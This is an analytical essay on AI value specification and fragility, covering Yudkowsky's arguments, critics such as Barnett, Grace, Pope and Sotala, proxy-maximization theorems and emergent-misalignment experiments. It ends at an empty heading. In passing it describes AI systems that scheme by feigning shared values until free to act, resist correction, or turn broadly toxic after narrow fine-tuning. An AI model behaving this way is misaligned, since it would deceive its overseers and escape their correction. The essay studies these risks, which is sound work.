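*Magical Categories* (August 2008) is about learning from examples. In 2001 the computer scientist Bill Hibbard had proposed that machines first learn to recognize happiness in people's faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then build what these machines had learned into more intelligent machines as basic values, so that human happiness would reward the more intelligent machines. Yudkowsky objected that such a machine might fill the galaxy with tiny molecular smiley faces.

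In his *Reply to AIRisk*, Hibbard complained that Yudkowsky had imagined an AI intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

Yudkowsky answered that the machine could tell human smiles from molecular smiley faces perfectly well, but he asked whether it would count both as smiles. If its training examples included human smiles, frowns, cats and boats, but no molecular smiley faces, the labels would fit a concept of "smile" that included the molecular faces just as well as one that excluded them.

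An enormous number of concepts usually fit any set of examples. A black-and-white picture of four pixels can take 16 forms, and there are 2¹⁶ = 65,536 ways to divide these into "smile" and "not smile". If a teacher labels ten of the 16 pictures, each of the other six could still belong to either group, so 2⁶ = 64 concepts fit every label. For a picture 256 pixels on each side, there are 2⁶⁵⁵³⁶ pictures and 2 to the power of that number of concepts. No teacher could label enough of these pictures to rule out all but one concept. What a learner concludes about new pictures therefore depends on its inductive bias, meaning its tendency to prefer some concepts over others that fit the same examples.

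Yudkowsky illustrated this with a well-known story that he couldn't trace to a source. Researchers trained a neural network on 100 photographs to detect camouflaged tanks, and it correctly classified another 100. It failed when the army tried it, because it had learned to distinguish cloudy days from sunny ones. In both sets, all the photographs with tanks were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the second set didn't expose the mistake.

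Yudkowsky thought moral concepts had a further difficulty, because people work out the boundaries of these concepts only when a new case arises. His example was Terri Schiavo, an American woman with severe brain damage whose family fought in court over whether to end her life support. Pictures of living and dead people from ancient Greece could not have taught a machine how to decide her case, because nobody there had to think about life support.

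Yudkowsky thinks a machine built to maximize smiles would be dangerous even if it had exactly the right concept of a smile, because it could wire people's faces into permanent smiles. Choosing the wrong thing to maximize is a separate failure from learning the wrong concept.

The argument about numbers shows that examples alone don't determine a concept, but it doesn't show that a machine will choose the wrong one. Children face the same problem and still learn what a cat is, because their biases suit the task. Neural networks now learn many ordinary concepts well too. Yudkowsky accepted that the problem could be solved, but not with a quick patch. His Schiavo example assumes a machine that sees only labelled pictures. A machine that reads what people have written can learn how they argued about her case and apply the same considerations to a new one.

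### Barnett's challenge

Language models train on enormous amounts of text written by people, learning to predict what comes next, and developers then train them further to follow instructions. Barnett (2023), in *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument*, argued that the models' success should make MIRI's researchers more optimistic.

Barnett disputed the claim that it would be hard to specify human values, meaning to produce a function that people could use to find out how good any outcome was. He did not accuse them of believing that AI would fail to understand those values. An AI could understand values but lie about them or say nothing. GPT-4, which OpenAI had released earlier that year, could answer moral questions openly and, he thought, nearly as well as an average person. He thought a later version might serve as an adequate "human value function". He acknowledged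 that this wouldn't make another AI care about the function's answers.

Barnett cited a 2017 talk in which Nate Soares, then MIRI's director, discussed the film *Fantasia*. Mickey Mouse tells a magic broom to fill a cauldron, and the broom floods the room. Soares called this "pretty realistic" as fictional depictions of AI go, and said Mickey's goal left out other things he cared about. Barnett pointed out that language models usually do what people mean by such requests. A year later, he restated his argument around that point. Many people on LessWrong had expected an AI to follow a flawed goal rigidly to its logical extreme, and he thought present models did not behave that way.

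### The reply about caring

Yudkowsky replied in the comments on *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* that he had never, since 1996, thought it would be hard for a superintelligence to predict what people would approve of. He considered it much harder to get all the hidden complexity of wishes into a machine's preferences than into its predictions. He compared knowledge of human values to smooth ball bearings in a perpetual motion machine, which would help but would not solve the main problem.

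Another participant suggested that the relevant quantity is the complexity of a goal given what the machine already knows. If *K* stands for Kolmogorov complexity, then, ignoring a small term,

*K*(goal) ≤ *K*(knowledge) + *K*(goal, given the knowledge)

Human values may be very complex, but a machine that has already learned about them may need only a short addition that picks them out. A commenter summarized Barnett's argument this way, as code that calls GPT and asks it what is good, and Barnett accepted the summary as reasonably accurate.

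The reply was that a program could just as easily dial a random telephone number and ask whoever answered. That program is also short, and nobody thinks it solves the problem. The comparison is unfair in one respect, because a stranger is slow and knows little about the decision, while a language model inside an AI could examine every plan in detail. But both programs work only if the AI treats the answer as its goal. Otherwise it might look for plans that get a favourable answer without being good, much as the Outcome Pump keeps anyone from pressing the Regret Button.

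Soares also doubted that good answers to ordinary dilemmas were enough. He thought it was easy to know that one should call an ambulance for a woman in labour, compared with naming a goal that would stay good when a superintelligence pursued it as far as possible. One reader traced much of the disagreement to two meanings of "human values". Barnett meant roughly what people say they value when asked, which a language model can report. Yudkowsky and Soares meant something closer to what people would conclude after much better thinking than anyone has yet done.

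Others questioned whether predicting and caring are so separate in present systems. A language model that follows instructions already acts on what it has learned about people, and nobody has a reliable way to tell whether it "only predicts". *Alignment will happen by default. What's next?*, from late 2025, describes AI models as really nice and somewhat naive, even after developers had trained them under growing pressure to succeed at tasks. *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be?* argues more cautiously that models learn concepts such as honesty and helpfulness early, which makes them more likely to shape what the models come to want. These points suggest that understanding may help with caring, but good behaviour in familiar situations doesn't establish what a far more capable system would do.

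### What the original essays said

In May 2024 Yudkowsky added a preface to *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, complaining that people were citing the essay as proof that he had expected superintelligences to have trouble understanding human values. He wrote that the essay's example was "not about an Artificial Intelligence literally at all" and that its point was the complexity of what a superintelligence would have to want.

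The original text supports Yudkowsky on the main charge. The Outcome Pump has no mind, so it can't misunderstand anyone. He never claims in the essay that an intelligent genie would fail to understand its owner, and he writes that a safe genie must "share the same values" as the person making the wish. Earlier, in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, he had written that saying what people want was the easiest part of the problem to explain and not the hardest part to solve.

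But the essay was more closely tied to AI than the preface suggests. It opens with genies of different power and intelligence, and *Magical Categories* refers readers to it on the difficulty of describing a concept directly to an AI. In that later essay Yudkowsky also wrote that "the real problem of Friendly AI is one of communication", and contrasted this with the beginner's idea that the problem is to force an AI to act against its own desires. He was still writing about what would go into the AI's goals, as he says now, but he presented even conveying the right concept as very hard. Barnett is therefore right that specifying values was part of the difficulty Yudkowsky described.

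MIRI's 2017 agenda warned that a system clever enough to work out its designers' intentions would not necessarily follow them, and that writing out those intentions in full was implausible even for simple tasks. Language models have made writing them out much less important, because people can now state a wish in ordinary words and expect the system to fill in most of the rest.

Systems with good language skills also arrived earlier than Yudkowsky expected. In 2010 he praised a commenter's remark that controlling the Earth's destiny was only modestly harder than understanding a sentence in English. Rob Bensinger, a colleague at MIRI, later acknowledged that neither he nor Yudkowsky had predicted such good language skills so soon. The timing matters because people can use a system that understands them while it is still too weak to be dangerous, for example to check the plans of other systems.

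### How well do language models predict moral judgments?

Language models predict people's judgments well on familiar questions. In 2023 Danica Dillion and colleagues reported that GPT-3.5's ratings of 464 moral scenarios correlated at 0.95 with average human ratings. In a 2025 study by her team, Americans rated GPT-4o's advice on ethical dilemmas as slightly more moral, trustworthy and thoughtful than the advice the philosopher Kwame Anthony Appiah gave in his *New York Times* column. The 2025 study tested how convincing the advice was, and people may prefer advice that is pleasant to read.

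High correlations can also hide mistakes. In a 2025 study, Sarah Schröder and colleagues took scenarios of the same kind and changed a few words in ways that greatly altered the meaning. People's ratings shifted much more than the models' did. The models may have relied partly on resemblance to familiar scenarios, which would be a milder version of the fault in the story about the tanks.

Also in 2025, Vanessa Cheung and colleagues found that models favoured doing nothing in moral dilemmas more strongly than people did. Most of the models also tended to answer "no", so their advice could reverse when the researchers reworded the question.

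Giuseppe Russo and colleagues tested models on 1,618 real dilemmas for which they knew how human opinion had divided. Their 2025 paper reports that the models matched people when nearly everyone agreed, but did much worse as disagreement increased. The models also gave reasons that drew on a narrower range of values than people's did. Newer models may do better. But people who used such a model's answers as a goal could leave out some human values without noticing, even though nobody had tried to reduce those values to a short list.

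## Would leaving out one value lose most of what matters?

In *Value is Fragile*, Yudkowsky argued that an incomplete version of human values would not be good enough. This would not follow just from human values being too complex to write down, because complex things can still be useful with a part missing. If a shopper forgets one thing on a list of 500, she still comes home with the other 499. An eight-character password is much simpler than her list, but it is useless with one character missing.

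Yudkowsky would welcome a future of strange beings who pursue pleasures he can't imagine and trade goods he has no words for. He expects such a future if things go right, but he thinks they will go right only if the future inherits human morals, together with the standards people use to revise them. Otherwise he expects something dull, such as a universe full of paperclips.

### A mind that never gets bored

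Yudkowsky imagines a mind with almost every human value except boredom, the dislike of repetition. It works out which experience is best and replays it until the end of time, everywhere it can reach. Suppose the experience is an evening among friends, with music, jokes and affection. Each replay contains all of these, so the mind has no reason to stop by its own standards. Most people would think the billionth replay added little or nothing.

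Yudkowsky also imagines a mind that has the feelings of discovery, love and helping a friend, though they don't correspond to anything real. Another mind makes real discoveries but isn't conscious, so nobody enjoys them. He says he doesn't know whether such an unconscious mind is possible. He claims that more than one value would be ruinous to leave out, but not that every value would be.

Yudkowsky argues that an intelligent mind need not dislike repetition. Some people expect otherwise because trying new things is useful, but he answers that it is useful only for finding the best option. A mind with a million years to fill might spend a thousand comparing experiences and the other 999,000 repeating the best one. People want novelty for its own sake, which he attributes to the way human brains happened to evolve.

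The boredom example relies on a moral judgment that not everyone shares. A hedonist who adds up pleasure would value the billionth replay as much as the first, and might think a future of such replays is the best possible one.

Yudkowsky's companion essay, *In Praise of Boredom*, also fits awkwardly with his general claim. He writes that losing any one of sympathy, boredom or consciousness would remove most of the future's expected value. He adds that people might want to befriend an alien species that had evolved only these three. Such aliens would have inherited nothing from human morals, yet their future would apparently be worth something.

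### Adding and multiplying

Whether leaving out one value would lose most of what matters depends on how values combine. Suppose a future has ten valuable components, each scored from 0 to 1. We could judge the whole by averaging the scores or by multiplying them.

| Scores | Average | Product |
|---|---|---|
| All ten at 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0 | 0.9 | 0 |
| Nine at 1, one at 0.9 | 0.99 | 0.9 |
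| All ten at 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.35 |

The average and the product use the same ten components, so complexity alone does not imply fragility. If one component is lost, the average falls by a tenth and the product falls to zero. A small error in one component lowers even the product only slightly, though small errors in many components at once can lower it much more.

Moorhouse and MacAskill (2025), in Forethought's *No Easy Eutopia*, suggest treating the value of the future as a product of many factors. They argue that a single moral mistake could ruin a future that everyone approves of and where people mostly get what they want. A related post, *How hard to achieve is eutopia?*, acknowledges that a great future looks comparatively easy to reach on some moral views.

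Human values probably combine partly by multiplication and partly by addition. Consciousness seems to multiply the value of other things, since it is hard to see what friendship or music would be worth if nobody experienced them. Jokes seem closer to an addition, because a future without them would be worse but hardly worthless. This fits Yudkowsky's qualification that only some omissions are ruinous.

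### What happens to an attribute the machine ignores

Even when total value is the sum of its components, leaving one out can be ruinous if that component can fall far below zero. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models this mathematically. In the model, a person cares about several attributes of the world and prefers more of each, but resources are limited, so the attributes can't all rise forever. The person gives a machine a proxy that includes only some of the attributes, and the machine maximizes it.

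Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. The designers' utility is the sum of these four values, and the squares of the four can't add up to more than 100. The designers tell the machine to maximize only revenue and engagement, which are easier to measure. The starting figures here are invented.

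| | Revenue | Engagement | Diversity | Well-being | Utility |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2 | 4 | 6 | 6 | 18 |
| Part of the way | 5 | 5 | 5 | 5 | 20 |
| Proxy at its maximum | 7.1 | 7.1 | 0 | 0 | 14.1 |

The machine does good at first but eventually causes harm. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that if it settles in one state, every attribute left out of its objective will be at its minimum. If diversity, for example, were any higher, the machine could reduce it and use the freed resources to raise revenue.

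How much this costs depends on how low the omitted attribute can go. Suppose there are two attributes, *a* and *b*, whose sum can't exceed 0, and

utility = −2^(−*a*) − 2^(−*b*)

With both *a* and *b* at 0, utility is −2. A machine that maximizes only *a* takes resources from *b*, and each unit that *b* loses roughly doubles the harm. Utility is about −1,000 after ten units and about −1 million after twenty. But if *b* can't fall below −3, utility never drops below about −8.

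Their main theorem applies when, for every level of utility, the set of possible states that reach that level is compact, which here means that it doesn't stretch to infinity in any direction. Pushing the world too far in any direction then makes it either impossible or undesirable. Under this condition, maximizing any incomplete proxy can make utility arbitrarily low, provided an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Without compactness, loss is no longer guaranteed. If utility were simply *a* + *b*, for example, moving resources from *b* to *a* would do no harm.

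The recommendation example doesn't strictly meet the theorem's conditions, although Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell present it as if it did. The theorem assumes that lowering an attribute always frees resources. When the constraint adds up squares, a diversity of −5 uses as many resources as a diversity of +5, so the machine gains nothing by lowering diversity below zero. Utility in the table therefore falls by about 4 points and then stops falling.

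The theorem supports Yudkowsky's claim only under demanding assumptions. The omitted attribute has to compete for resources with something the machine's objective rewards, and the machine has to pursue that fixed objective without limit.

### Changing the objective in time

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also let the person give the machine a new proxy at regular intervals or switch it off. This isn't enough if the machine behaves as badly as possible, because it might ruin an omitted attribute for a tiny gain. In that case, only switching it off immediately is guaranteed to avoid a loss.

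They therefore consider an "efficient" machine, which lowers omitted attributes only when this helps it raise the ones in its proxy. The person can safely choose for the proxy the attributes that would currently add the most utility for the resources they use. In the table, these are initially revenue and engagement, so the designers chose well. When all four attributes reach 5, the designers should switch the machine off, because trading one attribute for another can no longer help.

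The guarantee covers only small changes from the current state. The machine therefore has to change the world slowly enough for people to react, and it must not stop them from changing its objective. People also have to recognize which attributes matter most at each stage, even if they can't write all of them into one objective. Under these conditions, someone who had forgotten about boredom could add it when the replays became tedious.

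Another remedy is a machine that leaves every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in a suitable proxy is then a real gain, but it is hard to protect attributes that nobody has listed. In the model, combining this restriction with regular updates eventually leads to the best possible state.

### When nothing is missing but something is wrong

The theorem is about attributes that the proxy leaves out entirely. *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment* (Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues, 2026) describes a recent review by Neth, who found the work insightful but pointed out that a proxy might respond to every attribute and still be simpler than human values. Cross and colleagues studied such proxies, and also machines that agree with people about nearly every state of the world.

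One of their examples is a railway junction with two trains and four possible settings of the switches. People value the settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, where 0 means a crash. A machine might agree about the first three but value the crash at 1. It would then choose the crash, even though it is wrong about only one setting.

They prove that if people consider no state perfect, misjudging a single state can be enough to make the machine choose the worst outcome, however many other states it judges correctly. If people consider some states perfect, the machine chooses the worst outcome only if it misjudges more states than there are perfect ones. When states vary continuously, disastrous proxies exist no matter how strict the test of agreement is.

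These results show that a dangerous machine could pass a test of average agreement, but not that training is likely to produce one. The error has to be large and fall on a terrible state. A machine that rated the crash at 0.1 would also be wrong about one setting, but it would still let both trains go straight.

An error can also do great harm without making any state look better than the true goal. In *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025), an agent passes through an intermediate stage on the way to its goal, and a flawed reward gives that stage a small value of its own. Suppose the goal is worth 100 points but the agent can reach it only once in 1,000 steps, an average of 0.1 points per step. If waiting at the intermediate stage earns 5 points per step, the agent will stay there and never reach the goal, even though the error is a twentieth of the goal's value.

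### People disagree without disaster

People's values differ, yet few would consider a world that suited their neighbours to be worthless. In *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case*, Katja Grace (2022) infers that human values cover a region rather than a single point. If an AI's values fell inside that region, a future it controlled should be no worse, on average, than one controlled by some other person.

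The multiplying rule can accommodate this. Suppose two people both care about freedom and comfort, which receive shares *a* and *b* of the available resources. One person judges worlds by *a*^0.6 × *b*^0.4 and the other by *a*^0.4 × *b*^0.6. The first would give 60% of the resources to freedom and 40% to comfort. The second would score that world at 0.47, only 8% below the 0.51 he would give his own best world. But if the first cared only about freedom, she would leave no resources for comfort, and the second would score her world at 0.

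AI Impacts' *argument for ai x risk from variance in human values* includes the reply that similar people can want very different worlds once they pursue their values to the limit. Classical utilitarians would fill the universe with bliss, while negative utilitarians, who care only about reducing suffering, might prefer an empty one. Such people live together peacefully today, but none of them has the power to remake everything, so their coexistence is weak evidence about what a far more powerful agent would do. This example still involves leaving out a value, since negative utilitarians give happiness no weight.

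### Faces without noses

Grace makes the same distinction in her reply to *Value is Fragile*. She agrees that leaving out boredom might be disastrous, but thinks this shows only that value is lost if one component is set to zero. By that standard, she argues, human faces are fragile too, because a face without a nose looks wrong. A child drawing from memory might forget the nose, but machine learning systems trained on many photographs almost never leave it out.

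She thinks forgetting boredom is a mistake a person would make when writing values down from memory. A system that learned values from examples would more likely get their proportions slightly wrong, perhaps by caring a little too much about satisfaction compared with joy. She couldn't think of a value system that was very close to human values and still disastrous. She acknowledges an important exception, which is that training might produce a system that only pretends to share people's values until it is free to act. Its real values could be almost anything.

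Critics replied that a face generator produces typical faces, while a powerful planner searches for the plan with the highest score. The image that scores highest on a program's measure of "faceness" may look nothing like a face, and a thorough search is likely to find it. An animal that inspects thousands of foods finds a fake one in much the same way. People also recognize a bad face at once, but they could easily approve a plan whose faults they didn't understand.

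The faces are good evidence that learning from examples avoids crude omissions, but much weaker evidence that a learned standard would stay reliable if a machine searched hard for whatever scored highest on it.

### Does a machine need the whole of human value?

*Value is Fragile* is about the goals that shape the future, which need not be a machine's. If an AI did limited jobs and let people correct it, people would supply boredom and any other values it lacked. Grace points out that many useful systems don't need to search the world for new ways to achieve their goals. She adds that only long-term goals can be dangerous in this way, since a player who cares only about winning a timed chess game has no reason to stop and gather resources.

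One way to limit a machine is to stop it from always choosing the option that scores highest. Cross and colleagues mention quantilizers, which choose at random from a top fraction of the options. Suppose a machine has a million options and wrongly gives one disastrous option the highest score. A maximizer will choose it every time, but a quantilizer that uses the top 1% has a one-in-10,000 chance of choosing it. That risk may still be too high if the machine makes thousands of such choices.

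In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy argue that limiting capability by the right amount can produce valuable results as well as prevent disaster. They compare a robot that moves at random and merely falls over with a superintelligent robot that rearranges the world to suit a random objective. Their results apply to fixed objectives that judge only outcomes, and they assume that almost all outcomes have close to no value. This assumption is close to Yudkowsky's conclusion, so their proof can't persuade someone who doubts that conclusion.

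It may also help to keep a machine's behaviour close to behaviour that people already trust. *Correlated Proxies* (2024) proves a limit on how much harm such a machine can do when the proxy and the true goal are correlated under the trusted behaviour. But in some cases the method can't guarantee any improvement, because the trusted system never takes the better actions.

These approaches weaken the argument that an AI must hold all of our values because those values are fragile. They don't remove the problem, because a machine with a fixed goal may have a reason to resist correction, and the most profitable level of capability may be higher than the safest one.

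### When one bad habit spreads

Experiments on language models provide some evidence about whether training can change one learned value without changing others. In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues took models already trained to behave well and trained them further on examples of code with security flaws. According to *Re-Emergent Misalignment* (2025), the models wrote insecure code as expected, but they also began to give toxic and other troubling answers to general questions. The effect was strongest in OpenAI's GPT-4o and the coding model Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct. It didn't appear when the code was secure, or when the examples presented the flaws as educational.

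Researchers call this result emergent misalignment, and it also occurs without training on code. *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment* (2025) reproduced it by training GPT-4o on wrong advice about health, law, car maintenance and other subjects, using 6,000 questions per subject. Subtly wrong advice caused slightly more misalignment than obviously wrong advice. *Persona-Model Collapse in Emergent Misalignment* (2026) tested four families of models, and scores for good behaviour fell in all four after training on insecure code.

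*What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?* (Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues, 2026) found that the extra training makes a model behave much worse on some questions than on others, and that the model's internal activity beforehand partly predicts which ones. *Conditional misalignment* (2026) found that later training on good examples removed most of the bad behaviour, but not in every context.

*Innocuous-Seeming Data, Latent Ideology* (2026) reviews work on the causes of the broad change. Researchers have found features inside the models that correspond to a kind of persona, or character, and help cause the change. It also seems easier for a model to learn to play a bad character in general than to learn to misbehave in only one subject. The review includes the objection that training on only narrow data is unrealistic and that experimenters should mix in ordinary examples.

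These experiments suggest that a model's learned values are connected. Training a model to write insecure code also worsened its conduct in other areas, which would be surprising if it held each value separately. Yudkowsky's boredom example requires a mind that has lost one value and kept the rest, and this kind of training doesn't seem to produce such minds. The connection could help developers, since encouraging good conduct in one area might improve it in others, but it also means that a fault in one area can spread.

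The models' learned values were fragile in the sense that a few thousand examples were enough to disturb them. *Value is Fragile* addresses a different question, how much a future would be worth if a powerful mind pursued nearly the right values. The experiments did not test this, because the models answered questions and wrote code rather than shaping a future.

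## Does the story of human evolution tell us what trained AI will want?

In Yudkowsky's essays of 2007 and 2008, people design an AI and choose its goals. In *Optimization and the Singularity*, they write a program that then rewrites itself. In *Magical Categories*, a machine learns from examples what a smile is, but engineers still make smiles its goal.

In these essays, Yudkowsky used evolution mainly to discourage readers from assuming that a clever machine must want what people want. Evolution is a powerful optimizer, and it produced parasitic wasps. That lesson holds however people build AI. Later, he and others used the same history to predict what AI would want, and the strength of those predictions depends partly on whether building an AI resembles natural selection.

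### From design to training

Developers now make advanced AI by gradient descent, which repeatedly adjusts a neural network's parameters to reduce a measured error. Nobody writes the network's goals. In *AGI Ruin* (2022), Yudkowsky applied this method's vocabulary to human history, calling reproductive fitness the "outer loss function", the error that training reduces. He argued that people broke with it long after they took up farming, when contraception and other technology arrived in one burst that was quick by evolution's standards.

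In the same year Nate Soares warned of a "sharp left turn", in which an AI's abilities suddenly extend to many new tasks but the good behaviour its makers trained does not carry over. *Are humans misaligned with evolution?*, a discussion from 2023, quotes his example of apes that eat out of hunger and mate for pleasure, and whose descendants invent condoms when they become able to reason about fitness.

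Yudkowsky and Soares used the comparison again in their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of "If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies"* (2025), the book's main claim is that people who build superhuman AI will by default lose control of it. *Selective breeding as an alternate analogy for gradient* summarizes the reasoning of the fourth chapter, "You Don't Get What You Train For": evolution optimized people purely for reproduction, yet people use condoms, and there is no reason to expect training to go better.

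*Thou Art Godshatter* complicates this argument. The essay's imagined engineer states the goal outright and so avoids "the obvious failure mode where it invents condoms", and Yudkowsky blamed evolution's failure "above all" on its stupidity. Condoms were his example in 2007 of a mistake that engineers would avoid, but in 2025 they are an example of one that engineers will make.

The two positions are compatible, because the engineer in the 2007 essays could specify a machine's goal directly and today's developers can't. But the later argument depends on a premise missing from the essays, that gradient descent shares the limits that kept natural selection from making humans want genetic fitness.

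| Limit on natural selection | Does gradient descent share it? |
|---|---|
| It works by small steps, each of which has to help at once | Largely, because each adjustment follows the current slope of the error |
| It can't write a goal into a brain | Yes, because developers can reward behaviour but can't write a goal into a network |
| No brain had the concept of inclusive genetic fitness | No, because language models learn from text what people want |
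| It reaches the brain only through the genome | No, because it adjusts the network's connections directly |
| Drives for food and sex came long before planning | Partly, because a model picks up many habits from text before developers train it on tasks |

The premise is therefore partly true. Early humans had no concept of fitness, so they could not have adopted it as a goal. An AI that understands what its developers want might adopt that as its goal, but it might not. In *Scheming AIs* (2023), Carlsmith imagines freezing technology and letting selection act for far longer on people, who now have the concept of fitness. The people who came to dominate might value fitness itself, or something close to it, such as having as many children as possible. They might instead have different long-term goals, and spread their genes only to gain power for those goals. An AI of this second kind would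 do well in training to gain power for its own goals. Carlsmith adds that the comparison with AI training would be closer still if selection acted on whole brains instead of the genomes that build them.

### Pope's two levels

Quintin Pope, who co-developed shard theory, rejects the comparison entirely. *Evolution provides no evidence for the sharp left turn* (Pope, 2023) starts from the fact that selection adjusts genes rather than training brains. The genes set up a brain, which learns for a lifetime and then dies. If a brain changes twice a second, it makes over 1.2 billion changes in 20 years, while selection takes one step.

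For most animals, nearly all of that learning disappears at death. People pass some of it on through culture. Pope calculates that even if only one part in 10,000 survives, culture accumulates about 100,000 times as fast as genetic change. He thinks this explains why human abilities rose so suddenly. AI developers have no similar untapped source of learning, because they already use most of their computing power to train one large network, and they keep the result.

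Pope makes a similar argument about goals. Selection shaped the brain's rewards and way of learning, whereas gradient descent directly shapes the network that produces the behaviour. He therefore thinks a person learning from rewards within one lifetime is a much better model of AI training than a species evolving.

Pope also denies that modern people are an example of a system trained in one environment and then used in another. A girl who loves ice cream learned to want it during her own life, when she ate some and her brain's rewards made her want more. In his terms, she and her distant ancestor on the savannah are two training runs of the same system on different data.

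To get evolution's result, a developer would have to build a learner whose own reward did not include human values, give it billions of times more computing power than the process supervising it, and leave it alone. Pope compares learning from evolution to learning from a car maker whose cars exploded because insane clowns had fitted landmines as hubcaps, where other car makers need only avoid using landmines.

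Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes about AI, replied in *Response to Quintin Pope's evolution provides no evidence* that this standard would rule out most arguments from past cases. Historians can explain in detail how one bank failed, and other banks can still learn from it. The fair question is how much of the mechanism carries over to the new case. Another critic thought Pope's account of evolutionary history was misleading. Young chimpanzees, for example, learn from their elders how to crack nuts, so other animals also pass on some of what they learn before they die.

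Yudkowsky drew the opposite conclusion from the differences between the two processes. According to a summary of Pope's earlier essay, *My objections to "We're all gonna die with Eliezer Yudkowsky"*, Yudkowsky expects gradient descent to do worse than selection because it is less precise. A small genome has room for only fairly simple drives, while a network with billions of parameters has room for many strange ones. Pope wasn't convinced, and neither of them has measured which effect is larger.

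Pope's best point is that developers choose the reward and can change it when they see bad behaviour. His point about separate training runs is weaker. The girl learned to want ice cream, but the part that no longer tracks fitness is the reward for sugar and fat, which she inherited. Learning within a life is not an entirely comforting model either, because parents who praise a child for sharing may raise a generous adult or one who is good at winning praise.

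Selective breeding may be a better comparison than either. The AI researcher Paul Christiano argued in 2022 that if people were bred for friendliness, they would probably be friendly across the present range of human behaviour. He thought that if the smartest of the friendly people ran the breeding carefully, it might break down only at abilities far beyond today's. The hens and the dairy cows support part of this, and they also raise the question of how well developers can measure what they want.

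### Was fitness ever the target?

Kaj Sotala disputed the first step of the argument, that evolution optimized people for fitness. In *Genetic fitness is a measure of selection strength, not the selection target* (2023), he imagines someone breeding moths for paleness. A population of 100 moths carries 120 copies of a gene variant for pale wings and 80 copies of one for dark wings. The breeder picks the moths that look pale enough, and they pass on 5,400 pale copies and 2,600 dark ones. The pale variant's fitness is 5,400 ÷ 120 = 45, and the dark variant's is 2,600 ÷ 80 = 32.5. The breeder was selecting for paleness, and these fitness values only measure how strongly the breeder favoured it.

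The calculation is the same if birds do the selecting, but the traits they select for change. Dark moths spread in England when factory soot blackened the cities, and pale ones returned when the air cleared. Some bacteria also alternate between opposite traits. Those that make a toxin and its antidote kill their rivals. Once every survivor is immune, they lose the toxin, which takes energy to make, and then the antidote, so toxin-making bacteria can spread again. Sotala concludes that evolution selected for many particular traits at different times, unlike a developer who always rewards the same thing.

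He also thinks people still want what selection favoured. Parents could limit their families before contraception, since foragers have long practised infanticide. In one study of the Ayoreo of Bolivia, 54 of 141 births ended that way. Farmers, whose children work, have larger families than foragers, for whom children are a burden. In a 2022 survey, 78% of people had children or wanted them. On this view, people inherited a set of desires and a way of weighing them that still works as it always did. Training an AI to care about people would then resemble selecting for parental care, which has lasted.

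One commenter accepted most of Sotala's biology but rejected his conclusion, arguing that survival and reproduction describe the target of natural selection better than any colour does. A breeder's choice of colour determines which moths are fit, whereas in the wild dark wings spread after soot appears because they help moths survive and reproduce. Similarly, DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo might find a tactic useful early in training and useless later, but the criterion is winning throughout.

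Sotala answered by separating two versions of the argument from evolution. He agreed with the weak version, that a drive persists regardless of why it arose, so an AI that pursues the right goal in training may not do so elsewhere. He objected to the strong version, that human evolution gives a positive reason to expect an AI's behaviour to become unrecognizable.

The commenter thought the weak version was enough, because an old drive can produce completely new actions. For nearly all of history, nobody tried to wipe out a disease. Then people eradicated smallpox, out of the same curiosity, altruism and fear of death that their ancestors had felt.

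This reply succeeds. Sotala shows that calling fitness a target is imprecise, but a drive that has lasted can still lead to results that couldn't have been predicted from its origin. His hopeful comparison with parental care also relies on a drive that stayed close to reproduction, whereas the love of sugar did not. Soares makes a related point in *Humans aren't fitness maximizers* when he asks whether readers would give up enjoying what they see in exchange for more descendants. He grants that no small change to human psychology would greatly raise fitness, since selection would probably have produced it already, but living as a person still doesn't feel like maximizing fitness.

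### Eight billion people

Jacob Cannell thinks human evolution is a success story. In *Evolution Solved Alignment (what sharp left turn?)* (2023), he measures success by the number of copies of human genes. If a typical great ape species scores 1, he puts humanity above 10,000. The score rose enormously when human brains became powerful, whereas the worry about AI is that a powerful new mind will drive its makers' score to zero. He argues that if intelligence usually led species to stop reproducing, the historical record might show intelligent dinosaurs that suddenly died out, or the ruined cities of early relatives of the elephant.

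The missing ruins are poor evidence, because intelligence of this kind may be rare. The size of the human population is better evidence, but several commenters thought Cannell was using the wrong measure. Selection favours variants that become more common relative to their rivals, whatever happens to the total population, as with the gene for aggression in the henhouse. By that standard, people pass up obvious opportunities to spread their genes, since few men compete to donate sperm. Cannell replied that the choice of measure was a detail, because humanity has done well by any reasonable one.

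In the longest exchange, commenters pointed out that people may soon edit their genes freely, or copy their minds into computers and do without DNA. One said that nearly everyone whose views on this he knew would like to leave biology behind. Cannell said these were predictions, not evidence. It seemed circular to him to argue that evolution failed because people will one day abandon their genes, and then conclude that AI will abandon people.

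Another commenter asked Cannell to imagine developers who inspect an AI and find that it is planning to kill them, which would give them evidence of failure while they were all still alive. Cannell agreed that an observed plan is evidence, but said that one's own forecast is not. The commenter answered that transhumanists already say they would give up their biological bodies at the first chance.

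Cannell is right that nobody can count an event that hasn't happened, but the dispute is about what minds want, and people's wants are a present fact. A few enthusiasts are a poor sample of humanity, so their wants don't show that people will abandon their genes. They do show that success so far at spreading genes can't settle whether the minds behind it share that goal. A capable AI could likewise serve people well for years because its aims and theirs happened to call for the same actions.

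One participant explained that the history of life fits two criteria equally well, so the past can't decide between them. Evolution may reward only copies of genes in DNA molecules, or it may reward copies in any form that works like DNA, including a computer simulation. If people moved into computers, the outcome would score zero on the first criterion and possibly very high on the second.

The two sides also meant different things by success. A critic guessed that the future would reach about 1% of what was possible by evolution's measure. Cannell thought that was enough, and remarked that nobody says a man with $100 billion has failed to get rich because he doesn't own everything. By his standard, a future with AI would be a success if some people survived, even if it lacked most of what Yudkowsky hoped for in *Value is Fragile*.

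### What trained models have done

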